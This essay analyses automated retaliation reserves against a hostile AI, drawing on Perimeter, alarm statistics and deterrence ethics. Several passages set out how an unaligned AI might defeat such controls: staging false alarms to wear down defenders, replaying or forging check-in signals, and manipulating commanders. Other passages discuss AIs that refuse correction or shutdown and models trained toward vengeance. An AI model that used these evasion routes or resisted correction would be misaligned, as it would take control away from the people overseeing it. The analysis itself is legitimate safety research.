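Bayes' rule gives the chance that an alarm is real. Suppose, for illustration, that a reserve's sensors raise two false alarms a year, that one real attack is likely every thousand years, and that the sensors detect 99% of attacks. Real alarms then arrive at a rate of 0.00099 a year, and the chance that any given alarm is real is

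0.00099 / (0.00099 + 2) ≈ 0.0005

or about one in 2,000. Perfect detection would hardly change this, because nearly all the alarms would still be false. Two a year is also optimistic. It matches the worst American years for second-level alarms, but a reserve watching for intrusions and lost connections would probably have many more.

To be 90% confident, the reserve needs odds of 9 to 1 that the attack is real. The alarm alone gives odds of about 1 to 2,020. Further evidence would have to be

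9 × 2,020 ≈ 18,000

times likelier during an attack than otherwise. If each second brings new, independent evidence that doubles the odds, 14 seconds multiply them by 16,384, which is not quite enough, and 15 seconds by 32,768. So the reserve would need about 15 seconds. A missile crew could easily spare them, but the simulated flash worm would have finished in the first second or two.

The calculation fails if the evidence is not really independent. Suppose that one false alarm in a thousand comes from a flaw that feeds the same false data to every sensor. During such an alarm the evidence builds up exactly as it would in an attack. These alarms come 0.002 times a year, about twice as often as real attacks, so the reserve can never properly be more than

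0.00099 / (0.00099 + 0.002) ≈ 33%

confident, however long it waits. A reserve whose builders did not know about the flaw would calculate after 15 seconds that it was more than 90% sure, and it would be wrong about two times in three.

An alarm is more likely to be real in a crisis. If attacks were a hundred times as frequent then, the chance that an alarm was real would rise from one in 2,000 to about one in 20. But people can easily give tension too much weight. Barrett and colleagues quote Bruce Blair's account of how NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, radars and intelligence about Soviet intentions. Any two were enough for high confidence in an attack, so in a tense week a single false alarm might have been enough to reach it.

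### The price of an automatic rule

Suppose now that the reserve retaliates automatically, under a rule that fires on 1% of false alarms. Mistaken retaliations would come at a rate of 2 × 0.01 = 0.02 a year. That is a chance of about 2% in any one year, and over ten years it is

1 − e^(−0.2) ≈ 18%

If attacks still came once in a thousand years, even a rule that ignored 99% of false alarms would be responding to a real attack in only about one in 21 of its retaliations.

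The case for the rule is that it would deter attacks, so suppose that it deters all of them. Let A be the harm that an attack would do and M the harm done by a mistaken retaliation. Each year the rule prevents 0.001 × A of harm on average and causes 0.02 × M, so it is worth having only if

M < A / 20

In general, the rule pays if

false alarms a year × share that trigger it × M < attacks a year × share it prevents × A

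The table changes one input at a time to show how far each can move the result.

| Change | Mistaken retaliations a year | Attacks prevented a year | The rule pays if M is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02 | 0.001 | A / 20 |
| One attack likely every 20 years | 0.02 | 0.05 | 2.5 × A |
| Rule fires on one false alarm in 10,000 | 0.0002 | 0.001 | 5 × A |
| 100 false alarms a year | 1 | 0.001 | A / 1,000 |
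| Rule prevents only one attack in ten | 0.02 | 0.0001 | A / 200 |

The frequency of attacks is the input people are most likely to dispute. Once in a thousand years may be far too low for a world that contains a capable and hostile AI. If M and A were equal, the rule would break even at one attack every 50 years. However, the frequency should include only attacks that a slower reserve would have failed to deter. If hidden sites that can wait a month already deter most attacks, deterring those attacks should not be counted as a benefit of the automatic rule.

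A stricter rule can also reverse the result. A reserve that really waited for evidence 18,000 times more likely under attack than without one would act on at most about one false alarm in 18,000. But a flaw shared by all the sensors would keep that rate above some minimum, which the builders could not measure by testing for faults they already knew about.

The size of the harms also matters. Someone who thinks an attack would end human control of the future may consider A thousands of times worse than a mistaken blackout, and would accept the rule even with two false alarms a year. But a mistaken retaliation might start the war it was meant to prevent. If there is more than a 5% chance that an unaligned AI hit by mistake would respond with a full attack, then M is more than a twentieth of A, and making A larger does not help justify the rule because M rises with it. An AI that had been waiting,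 and lost its data centres for no reason it could see, might well respond that way.

The AI could also anticipate being attacked by mistake. In the earlier example, it would hold back only while it put the chance of an imminent human attack below about 3%. If it waited ten years under this rule instead of striking now, it would face an 18% chance of being hit by accident, six times that limit. The assumption that the rule prevents every attack is therefore very generous.

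### Alarms made on purpose

The calculations so far treat false alarms as accidents, but an opponent can cause them. Terrorists might feed false data into a warning system or, as Barrett warns, launch a rocket that resembles a missile. In the 2013 model, nuclear terrorism causes far fewer serious false alarms than ordinary faults do. But the model assumes that terrorists do not time their attacks to coincide with a crisis, and Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed important things an intelligent adversary would do. An unaligned AI would presumably choose when to cause a false alarm, for example while some of the reserve's sensors were down for repair.

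An AI would not usually want to provoke retaliation against itself. It might if it had already moved and the reserve would waste its weapons on empty buildings, or if the evidence pointed to somebody else. Otherwise it has more to gain from causing so many alarms that people stop believing them. Brown told Carter in 1980 that he was determined not to let repeated false alarms lead officers to ignore a real one. Hart and Goldwater similarly worried that a real attack might begin with stray data in the computers while officers were still looking for the source of the error.

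Suppose an AI raises the number of false alarms from two a year to 200. The chance that any one alarm is real falls from about one in 2,000 to one in 200,000. A rule that fires on 1% of false alarms would retaliate by mistake about twice a year, instead of once every 50 years. To restore the old rate, the defenders would have to make the rule a hundred times harder to trigger, which would probably make it slower or more likely to miss real attacks. The AI would also learn from each staged alarm how the reserve responds.

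A sensitive rule at least makes this tactic dangerous. An AI that staged 100 alarms would have a 63% chance of provoking retaliation at least once if the reserve fired on 1% of alarms, but only a 1% chance if it fired on one in 10,000. So making the rule stricter, the obvious way to prevent accidents, also makes it safer for an opponent to stage alarms. It is better to rely on evidence that is hard to fake. An AI could send 200 false intrusion reports with almost no effort, but it could not easily fake 200 burnt-out buildings.

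### When two automatic systems react to each other

A false alarm on one side can also produce a genuine warning on the other. When American crews started their engines in June 1980, Soviet officers could have detected the activity and raised their own alert, which American sensors might then have picked up. According to the National Security Archive, when journalists asked the Pentagon whether this could become a chain reaction, an official would not rule it out and said of the Soviets, "I hope they have as secure a system as we do".

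Suppose that each alert on one side causes an average of k alerts on the other, which can set off more alerts in turn. If k is below 1, a single false alarm leads to an average total of

1 / (1 − k)

alerts. That is two if k is 0.5 and ten if k is 0.9. If k is 1 or more, the average total has no limit. With k at 0.9, two accidental alarms a year become 20, and if each side's rule fires on 1% of its alarms, the chance of a mistaken retaliation rises from 2% a year to 18%. Each side might have tested its own system thoroughly and found nothing wrong, because k depends on both systems together.

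Automatic systems have interacted in this way on financial markets. One example is the American stock-market crash of 6 May 2010, according to a joint report by two federal regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission. An investment firm used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts (bets on the future level of share prices) worth about $4.1 billion. The program sold at a pace set to 9% of recent trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed trading programs bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another. This increased the volume, so the selling program sold faster. In one 14-second period, the high-speed traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold.

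The exchange's safeguard then stopped trading in the contracts for five seconds, and their price began to recover. Individual shares went on falling for a few minutes, some to a cent. Most prices were back near their earlier levels within about half an hour of the sale starting, and the exchanges cancelled the most extreme trades. No single program had to malfunction to cause the crash. There may also have been a manufactured signal. A British trader, Navinder Sarao, later pleaded guilty to placing large orders that he intended to cancel, and American prosecutors said he had contributed to the crash. Researchers disagree about how much he or the big sale contributed.

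The crash shows that fast programs can drive one another to extremes before people understand what is happening. It is weak evidence of how likely this would be between two AI systems in conflict, and in some ways it makes the danger look too small. Absurdly low prices gave traders an incentive to buy, which pushed the market back towards normal, while damage in a war tends to provoke more damage. The exchanges could cancel trades afterwards, but the destruction of a data centre cannot be undone. The market also had thousands of participants, and regulators could reconstruct what they did from complete records.

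Trading programs that shut themselves down as a precaution deepened the market crash, because fewer buyers remained. By contrast, an AI reserve that disconnected itself would usually slow an exchange of attacks, unless the other side interpreted the disconnection as preparation for an attack.

The pause worked because every order had to pass through an exchange that could stop all the traders at once. An aligned reserve and an unaligned AI would have no such intermediary, so each would have to pause itself, and neither could be sure that the other wouldn't use those five seconds to attack.

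## The Soviet Perimeter system and other dead-hand designs

The Soviet Union probably came closer than any other country to automating nuclear retaliation, with a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand. Herman Kahn, a strategist at RAND, had earlier imagined a computer that would automatically destroy the Earth after an attack on the United States, as Air Force Magazine's *Herman Kahn’s Doomsday Machine* (2014) recounts. Perimeter had the more limited purpose of getting launch orders to surviving missiles after an American strike had killed the people entitled to give them.

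David Hoffman, a journalist who wrote a history of the system, told Daily Kos (2009) that Soviet leaders came to fear decapitation in the late 1970s, when NATO was preparing to station Pershing II missiles in Europe. Beudot, in *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*, puts their flight time to Moscow at six minutes. Soviet command was also highly centralised. According to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, the loss of the top leaders and the central command post could have prevented any retaliation.

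### How Perimeter worked

Published accounts agree on most of the sequence:

1. In a crisis, Soviet leaders or the General Staff, the highest military body, would switch the system on.
2. Sensors would look for the flash, ground shock, radiation or air pressure of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory.
3. If they detected one, the system would check its links to the General Staff. If the links still worked, it would go no further.
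4. If the links were dead, authority to launch would pass to a small crew in a deep bunker.
5. The crew would launch command rockets, which carried radio transmitters instead of warheads. The rockets would fly over the missile fields broadcasting launch orders, and missiles could then fire without any help from their own crews.

According to Blair's *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (1993), the General Staff would activate the system by sending a "fail deadly" message to a special radio station. The message contained part of the codes that normally stop junior officers from firing missiles, so the station could assemble a complete launch order by itself. A buried antenna would then transmit the order to command rockets up to 600 miles away.

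The Soviets tested this chain on 13 November 1984. From a simulated war room in Leningrad, the General Staff activated a radio station near Moscow, which sent a launch order to a command rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site. The rocket flew within radio range of missile silos in Kazakhstan and relayed the order, and an SS-18 missile left its silo for a test area on the Kamchatka peninsula. American intelligence tracked the two launches, 40 minutes apart, and saw what looked like an ordinary test. The exercise is good evidence that a rocket could relay a launch order, but little evidence that the sensors worked, since there was no nuclear explosion for them to detect.

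### Whether it could fire without people

The main disagreement is about the crew. ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* (2009) includes accounts from Hoffman and from Valery Yarynich, a Soviet colonel who helped build the system. Hines, Mishulovich and Shull (1995) interviewed several other Soviet officials for *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*, a study for the Pentagon. Burr and Savranskaya (2009), in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, compare what the officials said, and *Dead Hand Revealed* (2010) summarises the interview with Vitalii Kataev.

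| Who | Connection to the system | Account |
|---|---|---|
| Bruce Blair | American specialist who interviewed its designers and operators | A small team carries out mechanical procedures, and the rest is automatic |
| Valery Yarynich | Helped build it | Officers in the bunker release the command rockets |
| David Hoffman | Historian of the system | The officers are a "human firewall"; the Soviets considered a fully automatic version and rejected it |
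| Varfolomei Korobushin | Former deputy chief of staff of the Soviet missile forces | Sensors launch the command rockets, and nobody has to push a button |
| Vitalii Kataev | Former Communist Party adviser on the defence industry | People can launch the rockets, or sensors can once leaders remove a block |
| Viktor Surikov | Engineer who says his team designed the automatic trigger | The military rejected the trigger, and it never entered service |
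| Andrian Danilevich | Former General Staff officer | The Soviets explored automatic systems but stopped because they were too dangerous and unreliable |

Surikov told Hines and colleagues that Marshal Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, had rejected the trigger on Korobushin's advice. Yet less than a year earlier, Korobushin had told them that the trigger was in place. Surikov's denial is somewhat credible, because an engineer has more reason to exaggerate his own design's success than to deny it. But he might not have known if the military later adopted the trigger.

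*The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* describes another automatic design, based on a countdown. A leader who received a doubtful warning could have started the countdown and stopped it if the warning proved false. If no order to stop arrived in time, the command rockets would have launched. Planners dropped the idea because they might not have been able to stop the countdown. The same work notes that almost no information about Russian nuclear command is public.

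Blair's team and Yarynich's officers may well be the same people. It remains unclear whether they were supposed to use their judgement or just operate the equipment. Hoffman says some people expected well-drilled soldiers to launch without hesitation, while others thought they would stop and think. According to Beudot, Yarynich believed they might refuse even during a real attack, because there would be no point in launching with half the world already destroyed.

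It seems well established that Perimeter had working command rockets and stayed off until a crisis. The evidence favours a human crew over a fully automatic trigger, but not conclusively. Perimeter's present condition is uncertain. In 2009 Blair thought it was largely unchanged, while Hoffman had seen signs that Russia was closing parts of it. Nicholas Thompson, a journalist who had interviewed Yarynich at length, said in an interview published by KPBS (2009) that he understood it was still in place but not on high alert.

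### Did it give leaders a reason to wait?

Blair, Hoffman and Thompson describe Perimeter as a way to take pressure off Soviet leaders. A leader who got an alarm could switch Perimeter on and wait. If the alarm was false, nothing would happen, and if the attack was real, retaliation would follow even if the leader died.

Without Perimeter, Soviet leaders had little time to decide whether to launch, according to Korobushin's figures. Soviet satellites could detect an American launch about 30 minutes before impact, but officers did not treat an attack as confirmed until radar tracked the missiles, about 14 minutes before the first explosion. Orders took 13 seconds to reach the launch sites, and missiles needed 60 seconds to get ready. That left leaders nearly 13 minutes to decide, and Korobushin allowed for them taking more than ten.

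The argument for waiting can be put as a comparison. Let p be the leader's confidence that the attack is real, e the chance that retaliation succeeds if the leader launches at once, and w the chance that it succeeds if the leader waits. Let V be the value the leader places on successful retaliation, and M the harm of launching by mistake. The leader does better to launch at once if

p × (e − w) × V > (1 − p) × M

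Suppose that V and M are equal, e is 0.9, and w is only 0.2 because the attack would probably kill everyone who could give the order. The leader would then launch if more than 59% sure of an attack. If Perimeter raised w to 0.8, the leader would need to be 91% sure. These numbers are invented, but a higher w would raise the threshold with other numbers too.

In practice, Perimeter did not replace launch on warning. Korobushin said that all Soviet calculations about what forces to build assumed that Soviet missiles would launch before American ones landed. Blair believed that Perimeter had made everyone safer, but in 2009 he also saw its survival as a sign that both countries still planned to launch quickly. No well-known case shows a leader waiting because of Perimeter. Petrov's false alarm came before the system entered service, and satellite data probably explains Russian restraint in 1995.

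The other objection is that the Soviets told almost nobody about Perimeter. Their own arms negotiators did not know about it, and neither did George Shultz, the American secretary of state when it entered service. The interviewer asked Thompson why anyone would hide a deterrent. Thompson replied that the Soviets were secretive by habit and feared that the United States would disable or trick the system. He also thought they had built it to restrain themselves, by removing the need to act on a warning that might be false.

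This answer works for w, which depends only on what the leader believes. But a secret system can't raise q, which is the attacker's estimate. The United States might have attempted a decapitation strike, wrongly expecting no retaliation. A secret dead hand in an aligned reserve would have the same defect. Its builders could announce it while hiding its location and workings, but an unaligned AI might suspect a bluff.

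### American rockets and delegated authority

The United States instead kept an airborne command post flying around the clock, so that somebody could order retaliation if Washington was destroyed. Thompson thought this had much the same effect as Perimeter, except that the Americans told the Soviets about it.

The Americans also had communications rockets, the Emergency Rocket Communications System, which from the 1960s until 1991 could broadcast a recorded launch order to forces that had lost their ordinary links. People had to record the order and fire the rocket, so the system couldn't order a launch if the commanders were dead. Korobushin complained about American flying command centres that used a recording of the president's voice, and said that in 1977 the Soviets had developed something similar but better.

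Predelegation was meant to allow retaliation even if an attack killed the national leaders. Blair says American military commanders could order nuclear retaliation if they lost contact with the national authorities and there were signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. Perimeter tested for nearly the same conditions. Such arrangements existed from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, and in 1993 Blair presumed that they were still in force. He also wrote that, contrary to popular belief, the militaries of both countries held all the codes they needed to launch an all-out attack without their presidents.

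Predelegation gives several officers the power to start a war, and any of them might misjudge the situation or act on their own. But each can look at the wider evidence, and an attacker has to find and kill them all. Perimeter needed only one crew, which made mistakes by individual officers less likely but put control of most of the missile force in one place. A reserve that divided authority among several AI systems would be closer to American predelegation, as long as the systems were not copies of one model.

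### A proposal for an American dead hand

In 2019 two American writers on nuclear strategy, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, proposed in War on the Rocks that the United States might need an automated response system based on AI. According to the summary in *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), they reasoned that hypersonic weapons, stealthy cruise missiles and nuclear-armed underwater drones leave less time to respond, so a first strike might cripple American command before anyone could order retaliation. They argued that automation would deter such a strike by making retaliation certain again.

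Nearly everyone else who has written on the subject opposes taking people out of the decision. Jessica Cox and Heather Williams are fairly optimistic about AI in nuclear forces and think it could improve early warning, but they wrote in 2021 that a person accountable for the decision must make it. Other critics expect the machines to fail. An automated flight-control system caused fatal crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019, after far more testing than anyone could give a system for nuclear war. People may also trust a machine too much, so an officer in Petrov's position might believe it without question.

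Such a system can also reflect its builders' fears. The Soviet program VRYAN estimated the risk of an American first strike, but its operators gave it mainly information that supported their belief in American aggression. Its output contributed to the war scare of 1983, when the Soviets raised the readiness of their forces during a NATO exercise.

An enemy could also try to hack the system, either to stop it from firing or to make it fire at someone else. Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues ran war games in which some teams had secret access to their opponent's nuclear command network. Many teams used it, and in one scenario between 11% and 21% of the teams with access launched a nuclear attack. An enemy that thinks it can switch off a dead hand might therefore be more likely to attack.

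The proposal also seems to solve the wrong problem for the United States, since American submarines can already wait for orders and predelegation can ensure that someone is able to give them. Lowther and McGiffin's reasoning fits an aligned reserve better, because an attack on software could be over in seconds. An automatic system would still have to recognise that attack.

### Does automation make a threat more believable?

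Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether people take an automated nuclear threat more seriously than one that a leader has to carry out. An automated threat could be more credible because a leader may back down at the last moment to avoid a ruinous nuclear war, while a computer won't factor in that ruin unless its programmers make it do so.

All three of their experiments used a story set in 2030, in which Russia has invaded Estonia. Vladimir Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there. Participants first read a vague version of the warning, then one in which Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO ignores him. In one variant he would give the order himself, and in the other an AI system would launch automatically. In both variants, British and American intelligence have confirmed the arrangement.

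In the first experiment, in September 2023, 800 members of the British public each read one of the two explicit threats. Those who read the automated version put the chance of a Russian nuclear strike about 12 percentage points higher. They were also more likely to strongly oppose defying Putin (20%, against 10.9%). But they also thought accidental nuclear use was about 13 points more likely.

In that experiment, Schwartz and Horowitz stated explicitly in the story that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. They removed this wording for the second experiment, in February 2024, with about 1,060 members of the public. Automation still made the threat more credible but no longer had a statistically significant effect on willingness to defy the threat.

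The third experiment, in October 2024, surveyed 117 British members of parliament, who read both explicit versions in random order. They put the chance of nuclear use at 38.5% without automation and 39.1% with it, and their estimates of the risk of an accident did not differ significantly. But automation reduced the share willing to defy Putin by about nine percentage points. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that, when a machine was involved, the politicians were less sure of their estimates or thought the public would more readily forgive them for giving in.

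The results are mixed, and Schwartz and Horowitz do not recommend that anyone build a dead hand. The experiments are also only partly relevant to a reserve. They concern an aggressor using threats to keep territory, while a dead hand would punish a first strike. Retaliation after a devastating attack may already be believable without automation. The participants were also human, whereas an unaligned AI would not need an excuse that voters would accept and might study the automated system closely enough to find a way to defeat it.

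### Fitting the design to an aligned reserve

Each part of Perimeter would need a replacement in a reserve, and every replacement is an inference from the Soviet design.

The first part is the person who switches it on. For a reserve, this could be a head of government or several officials who have to agree. Perimeter stayed off in normal times, which left few opportunities for an accident. When Hines asked Korobushin whether an earthquake could set it off, he answered only that the system was not on. But a worm that takes half a second, or code already hidden in the reserve, might strike without a preceding crisis. To cover those attacks, people would have to leave the system on all the time. It would then be open to accidents for roughly 600 times as long as a system switched on only during crises, which total about 14 hours a year in the 2013 model.

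The blast sensors are harder to replace. Hardly anything except a nuclear explosion produces a flash, a ground shock and radiation together. An AI could take over a reserve without destroying anything, so sensors would have to detect cut power lines, broken seals on computer cabinets or altered software. Accidents and burglars can also cut power lines and break seals, and an attacker who controls the software may be able to hide changes to it. Guards could inspect the machines and report by radio, but they might see nothing wrong with a machine under an attacker's control.

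A dead-hand system can also check for silence from human command. The simplest test is whether a regular message arrives. If none comes for, say, a day, the system treats its commanders as dead. Enemies can study such messages. Gelii Batenin, a Soviet general, told Hines and colleagues that his side listened to the hourly test signal on the channels for releasing American nuclear weapons, and believed it would recognise a real order. An AI that recorded a reserve's daily message could replay it after killing the senders, and the system would never fire.

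Cryptography can prevent simple replays. The system sends out a new random number each day, and a commander returns it with a digital signature that only the commander's secret key can produce. An attacker then has to steal the key. Requiring signatures from several people makes theft harder but also makes silence more likely when nothing is wrong.

Suppose five people hold keys. Each fails to answer on 2% of days for innocent reasons, and an attacker can steal each key with probability 0.3. The results below assume that all of these events are independent.

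| Signatures needed each day | How often the system hears silence by accident | Chance that an attacker can forge signs of life |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Practically never | 83% |
| 2 | Once in about 3,500 years | 47% |
| 3 | Once in about 35 years | 16% |
| 4 | Between once and twice a year | 3% |
| 5 | About 35 days a year | 0.2% |

Three signatures look like a reasonable compromise. Waiting for several silent days in a row would make accidents much rarer, but it would also give the AI more time to spread. The independence of the five people is doubtful, however, because a network fault could cut them all off together, and one flaw in the devices that store the keys could give an attacker every key.

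An ordinary outage is therefore more dangerous for a reserve than it was for Perimeter. A broken telephone line could cut off communication with Soviet commanders, but it could not also cause a nuclear explosion, which Perimeter required too. A large power failure or a solar storm could black out several of the reserve's sites and cut off its commanders at the same time. One innocent cause would satisfy both conditions, so requiring both would provide little extra protection.

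An attacker can also get around a dead-hand system by controlling the commanders and leaving them alive. Perimeter tested whether commanders were in contact, which made sense against an enemy expected to kill them. However, a commander whom an AI has kidnapped, blackmailed or persuaded can keep signing the daily check-in. A secret duress code that looks normal to a kidnapper but warns the system might help against force, but commanders whom the AI has persuaded would not want to use it. No sensor could distinguish a commander whom an AI has manipulated from one with good reasons for making peace.

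People could staff the bunker if retaliation can wait for minutes or longer. They could refuse to retaliate, as Yarynich hoped, but they would probably have only the data from the sensors and radio links, so they might not notice if it was false. An aligned AI could act faster and compare more evidence, but it would have to be a different model from those in the rest of the reserve to avoid a common-mode failure.

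Finally, the reserve needs a way to send orders to its surviving sites, as Perimeter's command rockets were designed to do. Radio might be enough, or each site could hold its own instructions in advance. With a central command post, one set of codes might control the whole reserve, and an AI that captured them could turn it against the people it was meant to protect. Splitting the codes between several posts would reduce this danger, but an attacker could then prevent retaliation by destroying fewer posts than if each held the full set.

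### A switch aimed at an AI's wish to survive

One suggestion from an online forum is to shape the AI's motives as well. Before creating an AGI, people would make sure it would have a strong desire to survive, and would set up dead man's switches to destroy it if humanity fell. The AI would know about the switches. Humans would give up the power to change the arrangement afterwards, because an AI might manipulate them into dismantling it.

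Instead of survival, the AI could desire anything that is easy to specify and easy to destroy, such as a painting on the moon in a case that catches fire on a signal from Earth. One advantage is that humans would choose what the AI had to lose instead of having to guess.

But the plan requires developers to give an AI a lasting preference of their choice. If they could do that, they might do better to give it a preference against killing people. The suggestion's author anticipates this objection and answers that a desire to survive is probably easier to specify than human values. That may be true, but an AI with a strong desire to survive would also have a strong reason to disable the switches.

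The proposal even extends to threatening the whole surface of the Earth, on the grounds that the switch would work only after humanity had lost. A false alarm would then kill everyone the switch was supposed to protect. Threatening the painting would be much safer, but the proposal also describes how an AI might save the painting by keeping the people who hold the switches alive in comas while killing everyone else.

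## Commitments to retaliate that cannot be withdrawn

A reserve may survive an attack intact and its commanders may still decline to use it. In the calculation of q, the attacker's estimate of the chance of retaliation, this is the decision term. A simple argument puts it close to zero:

1. Once an attack has succeeded, retaliation harms the survivors and saves nobody.
2. An agent that cares about the survivors will not harm them for nothing.
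3. The attacker knows this.
4. The attacker therefore expects no retaliation, and nothing deters it.

Supporters of automatic retaliation argue that it prevents an attacker from counting on the victim's mercy or good sense. If a machine will retaliate whatever anyone wants, nobody can choose to hold back after the attack.

Suppose an unaligned AI has a 20% chance of attacking humans who have no machine that automatically retaliates, and a 1% chance of attacking humans who have one. An attack does 100 units of harm to people, and retaliation adds 30, perhaps because both sides use the same power grid. Expected harm is 0.2 × 100 = 20 without the machine and 0.01 × 130 = 1.3 with it, so building the machine looks clearly worthwhile if we ignore false alarms. But if the attack comes anyway, people suffer 130 units with retaliation and 100 without it, so anyone who could still switch the machine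 off would do so.

### When retaliation would not be pointless

In *Devil's bargains and the real world*, the philosopher David Lewis (1984) thought this argument had nothing to do with actual nuclear deterrence. A president who had just suffered an attack would know that there had been many explosions and roughly where some of them were, but not how many weapons the enemy had left or whether there was still a country to protect. A counterattack might be useless, but it might also destroy the enemy's unfired weapons or stop the war, so nobody could ever knowingly face a choice about purely useless vengeance.

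Lewis concluded that it was enough to intend to retaliate only if, and only as far as, retaliation would be right. He wrote that this intention "provides deterrence galore", because even a strike aimed only at the enemy's unfired weapons would destroy much else, and the enemy would badly want to keep those weapons.

The same could be true of an aligned reserve. An unaligned AI that had started killing people would probably need its data centres and power stations to finish the job. Let h be the harm retaliation does to survivors, H the further harm the AI would otherwise do to them, and s the chance that retaliation stops it. Retaliation helps the survivors if

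s × H > h

With h = 30 and H = 200, a 20% chance of stopping the AI is enough to make an agent that cared about the survivors want to retaliate, since 0.2 × 200 = 40, which is more than h. The agent's threat would then be credible without a machine.

However, the attacker has some control over these numbers. An AI that had taken what it wanted could stop, and offer to leave the survivors alone unless they retaliated. If they believed the offer, they would expect retaliation to bring on harm instead of preventing it. The AI could also raise h by running its computers on the grid that supplies the survivors' hospitals, or lower s by moving out of reach. Lewis's answer works best against an attacker that can't reassure its victims, and an AI that had just killed millions of people might find it hard to reassure the survivors.

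If nobody survives an attack, retaliation can neither save nor harm people. An aligned AI that cared only about people would then have no reason to break a promise to retaliate, so a threat to avenge complete extinction may be easier to believe than a threat to avenge a partial defeat.

### Giving up the choice

Thomas Schelling addressed the credibility problem in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) by arguing that having fewer options can strengthen a bargainer. An army that burns the bridge behind it cannot retreat, so an enemy that sees the fire must decide whether it wants to fight to the finish. Kavka's *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978) gives the example of a small country that may avoid invasion because it is disposed to resist any invader, even if resisting would be suicidal.

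Schelling also described the "threat that leaves something to chance". A government that would never choose nuclear war can still take a step that might lead to one, such as sending troops into a crisis where events could get out of control. The threat is believable because carrying it out creates only a risk of disaster, which a government might accept even if it would never accept certain disaster.

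Herman Kahn's imaginary doomsday machine is the extreme case of a commitment to retaliate that cannot be withdrawn. In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), he wrote that a deterrent should be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, unlikely to go off by accident, and controllable. The machine would be about as frightening and inexorable as possible, but he rejected it because nobody could control it. If it failed to deter, it would kill too many people too automatically. The Soviet Perimeter system, the nearest working example, threatened less destruction and apparently kept a crew in the bunker.

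### Whether it can be right to carry out the threat

Kavka asked what morality requires of a defender who would have no good reason to retaliate. He described a "special deterrent situation", in which four things are true:

- To prevent a terrible and unjust attack, the defender probably has to form a real intention to harm innocent people, because the attacker would see through a bluff.
- The intention would very probably prevent the attack.
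- The retaliation would do about as much harm as the attack, or less.
- If the attack came anyway, the defender would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate.

Kavka drew three conclusions that each contradict something most people believe. It can be right to intend an act that would be wrong to carry out, because the intention itself has good effects. However, a rational and morally good person can't form that intention, because a rational intention must be based on reasons for doing the act, and here all the reasons are against it. It could therefore be right for a good person to try to become a worse one, for instance through re-education meant to produce a desire for revenge.

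Many people reject the first of these claims. McMahan writes in *Deterrence and Deontology* that the most familiar objection to nuclear deterrence is that it requires a conditional intention to do something immoral. He does not accept that objection, though he thinks there are other strong moral arguments against nuclear deterrence.

David Gauthier argued in a 1984 paper that if it is rational to adopt a deterrent intention, it is also rational to act on it, even though the act would be irrational by itself, because anyone who accepts the policy must accept what it requires. Lewis replied that forming the intention and later retaliating are separate actions, so one can consistently approve of the intention and condemn the retaliation, even if the first could cause the second. Brams and Kilgour thought Gauthier's calculation made sense only if a prior commitment guaranteed the retaliation.

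In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) gave up part of his earlier position. He compared threats with promises, using two farmers who each need help with the harvest. A farmer who gets help by promising to return it is better off keeping the promise than if he had never made it. But carrying out a failed threat leaves the person who made it worse off than if he had never made it, and by then he knows this.

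A policy of making threats can be rational even if carrying out one of them leaves the threatener worse off. A firm that retaliates against every competitor who cuts prices may lose money on one occasion and still do better than if it had never adopted the policy. But Gauthier made an exception for "apocalyptic" threats, which would be disastrous for whoever carried them out. No earlier successes could make up for the disaster, so he concluded that a rational agent can't sincerely make such a threat. MacIntosh's *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality* finds problems with both of Gauthier's theories and proposes another.

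Gauthier's retreat affects how a reserve should be designed. A rational agent might be able to follow through on a policy that included a month-long blackout of the AI's data centres, but not on one that included a retaliation that killed the survivors. The threat of such a retaliation would be credible only if a machine carried it out without weighing reasons.

### Why a faithful AI makes a poor avenger

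An aligned AI resembles Kavka's rational and good agent by design. The more faithfully it serves people, the surer an attacker can be that it won't add to their suffering when doing so would achieve nothing. Bluffing would probably fail too. An attacker with a stolen copy of the model could run it through thousands of simulated attacks and see whether it retaliated, unless the model could recognise a simulation. The same test would make a real willingness to retaliate very credible.

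Kavka notes that a defender can hand the decision to people known to want revenge, to a machine that retaliates automatically, or to a later version of himself that he has deliberately corrupted. The reserve's builders could do something similar by training some of its models to value revenge above the people they protect. The builders would then be arming an AI they had made partly unaligned, and they would have to be confident that its vengefulness would show only after a real attack.

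Kavka argues that a defender who is already corrupt enough to retaliate might do wrong by reforming, because the attacker would have nothing left to fear. Engineers who discovered that the reserve's models were too vengeful would face the same dilemma, since correcting the flaw would weaken the deterrent.

### The conflict with corrigibility

A corrigible AI lets the people responsible for it change its goals, interrupt it or switch it off, and does not deceive them or work around them. Researchers want AIs to be corrigible because nobody can be sure that training has given an AI the goals its makers intended.

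Irrevocable retaliation requires a machine that refuses orders to stop, resists anyone who tries to disconnect it and rejects changes to its rule, even if the orders are genuine and the alarm is false. If people could call off the retaliation, survivors of a real attack who saw no point in it would do so. An attacker could also capture the people with that authority or forge their orders. An unaligned AI resisting shutdown would behave in much the same way, so outside observers might be unable to tell a working deterrent from a failure of alignment.

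The builders could confine the refusal to a simple device and keep every AI in the reserve corrigible. People would then lose control of one mechanism, which is less dangerous than losing control of an AI that can plan. But like any dead hand, the device might be unable to distinguish an AI's attack from a power failure.

Another possibility is an AI that accepts correction until it detects an attack and refuses correction afterwards. It would be out of human control only for the days needed to retaliate. But a false alarm would also make it refuse correction, just when people would most need to stop it.

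### Threats that an AI might ignore

Even certain retaliation deters an AI only if the AI believes it will happen, has something to lose and lets the threat affect what it does. The AI might have a policy of ignoring threats. There is little point in threatening an agent known never to give in, so it should attract fewer threats than one that gives in whenever resisting would be worse for it.

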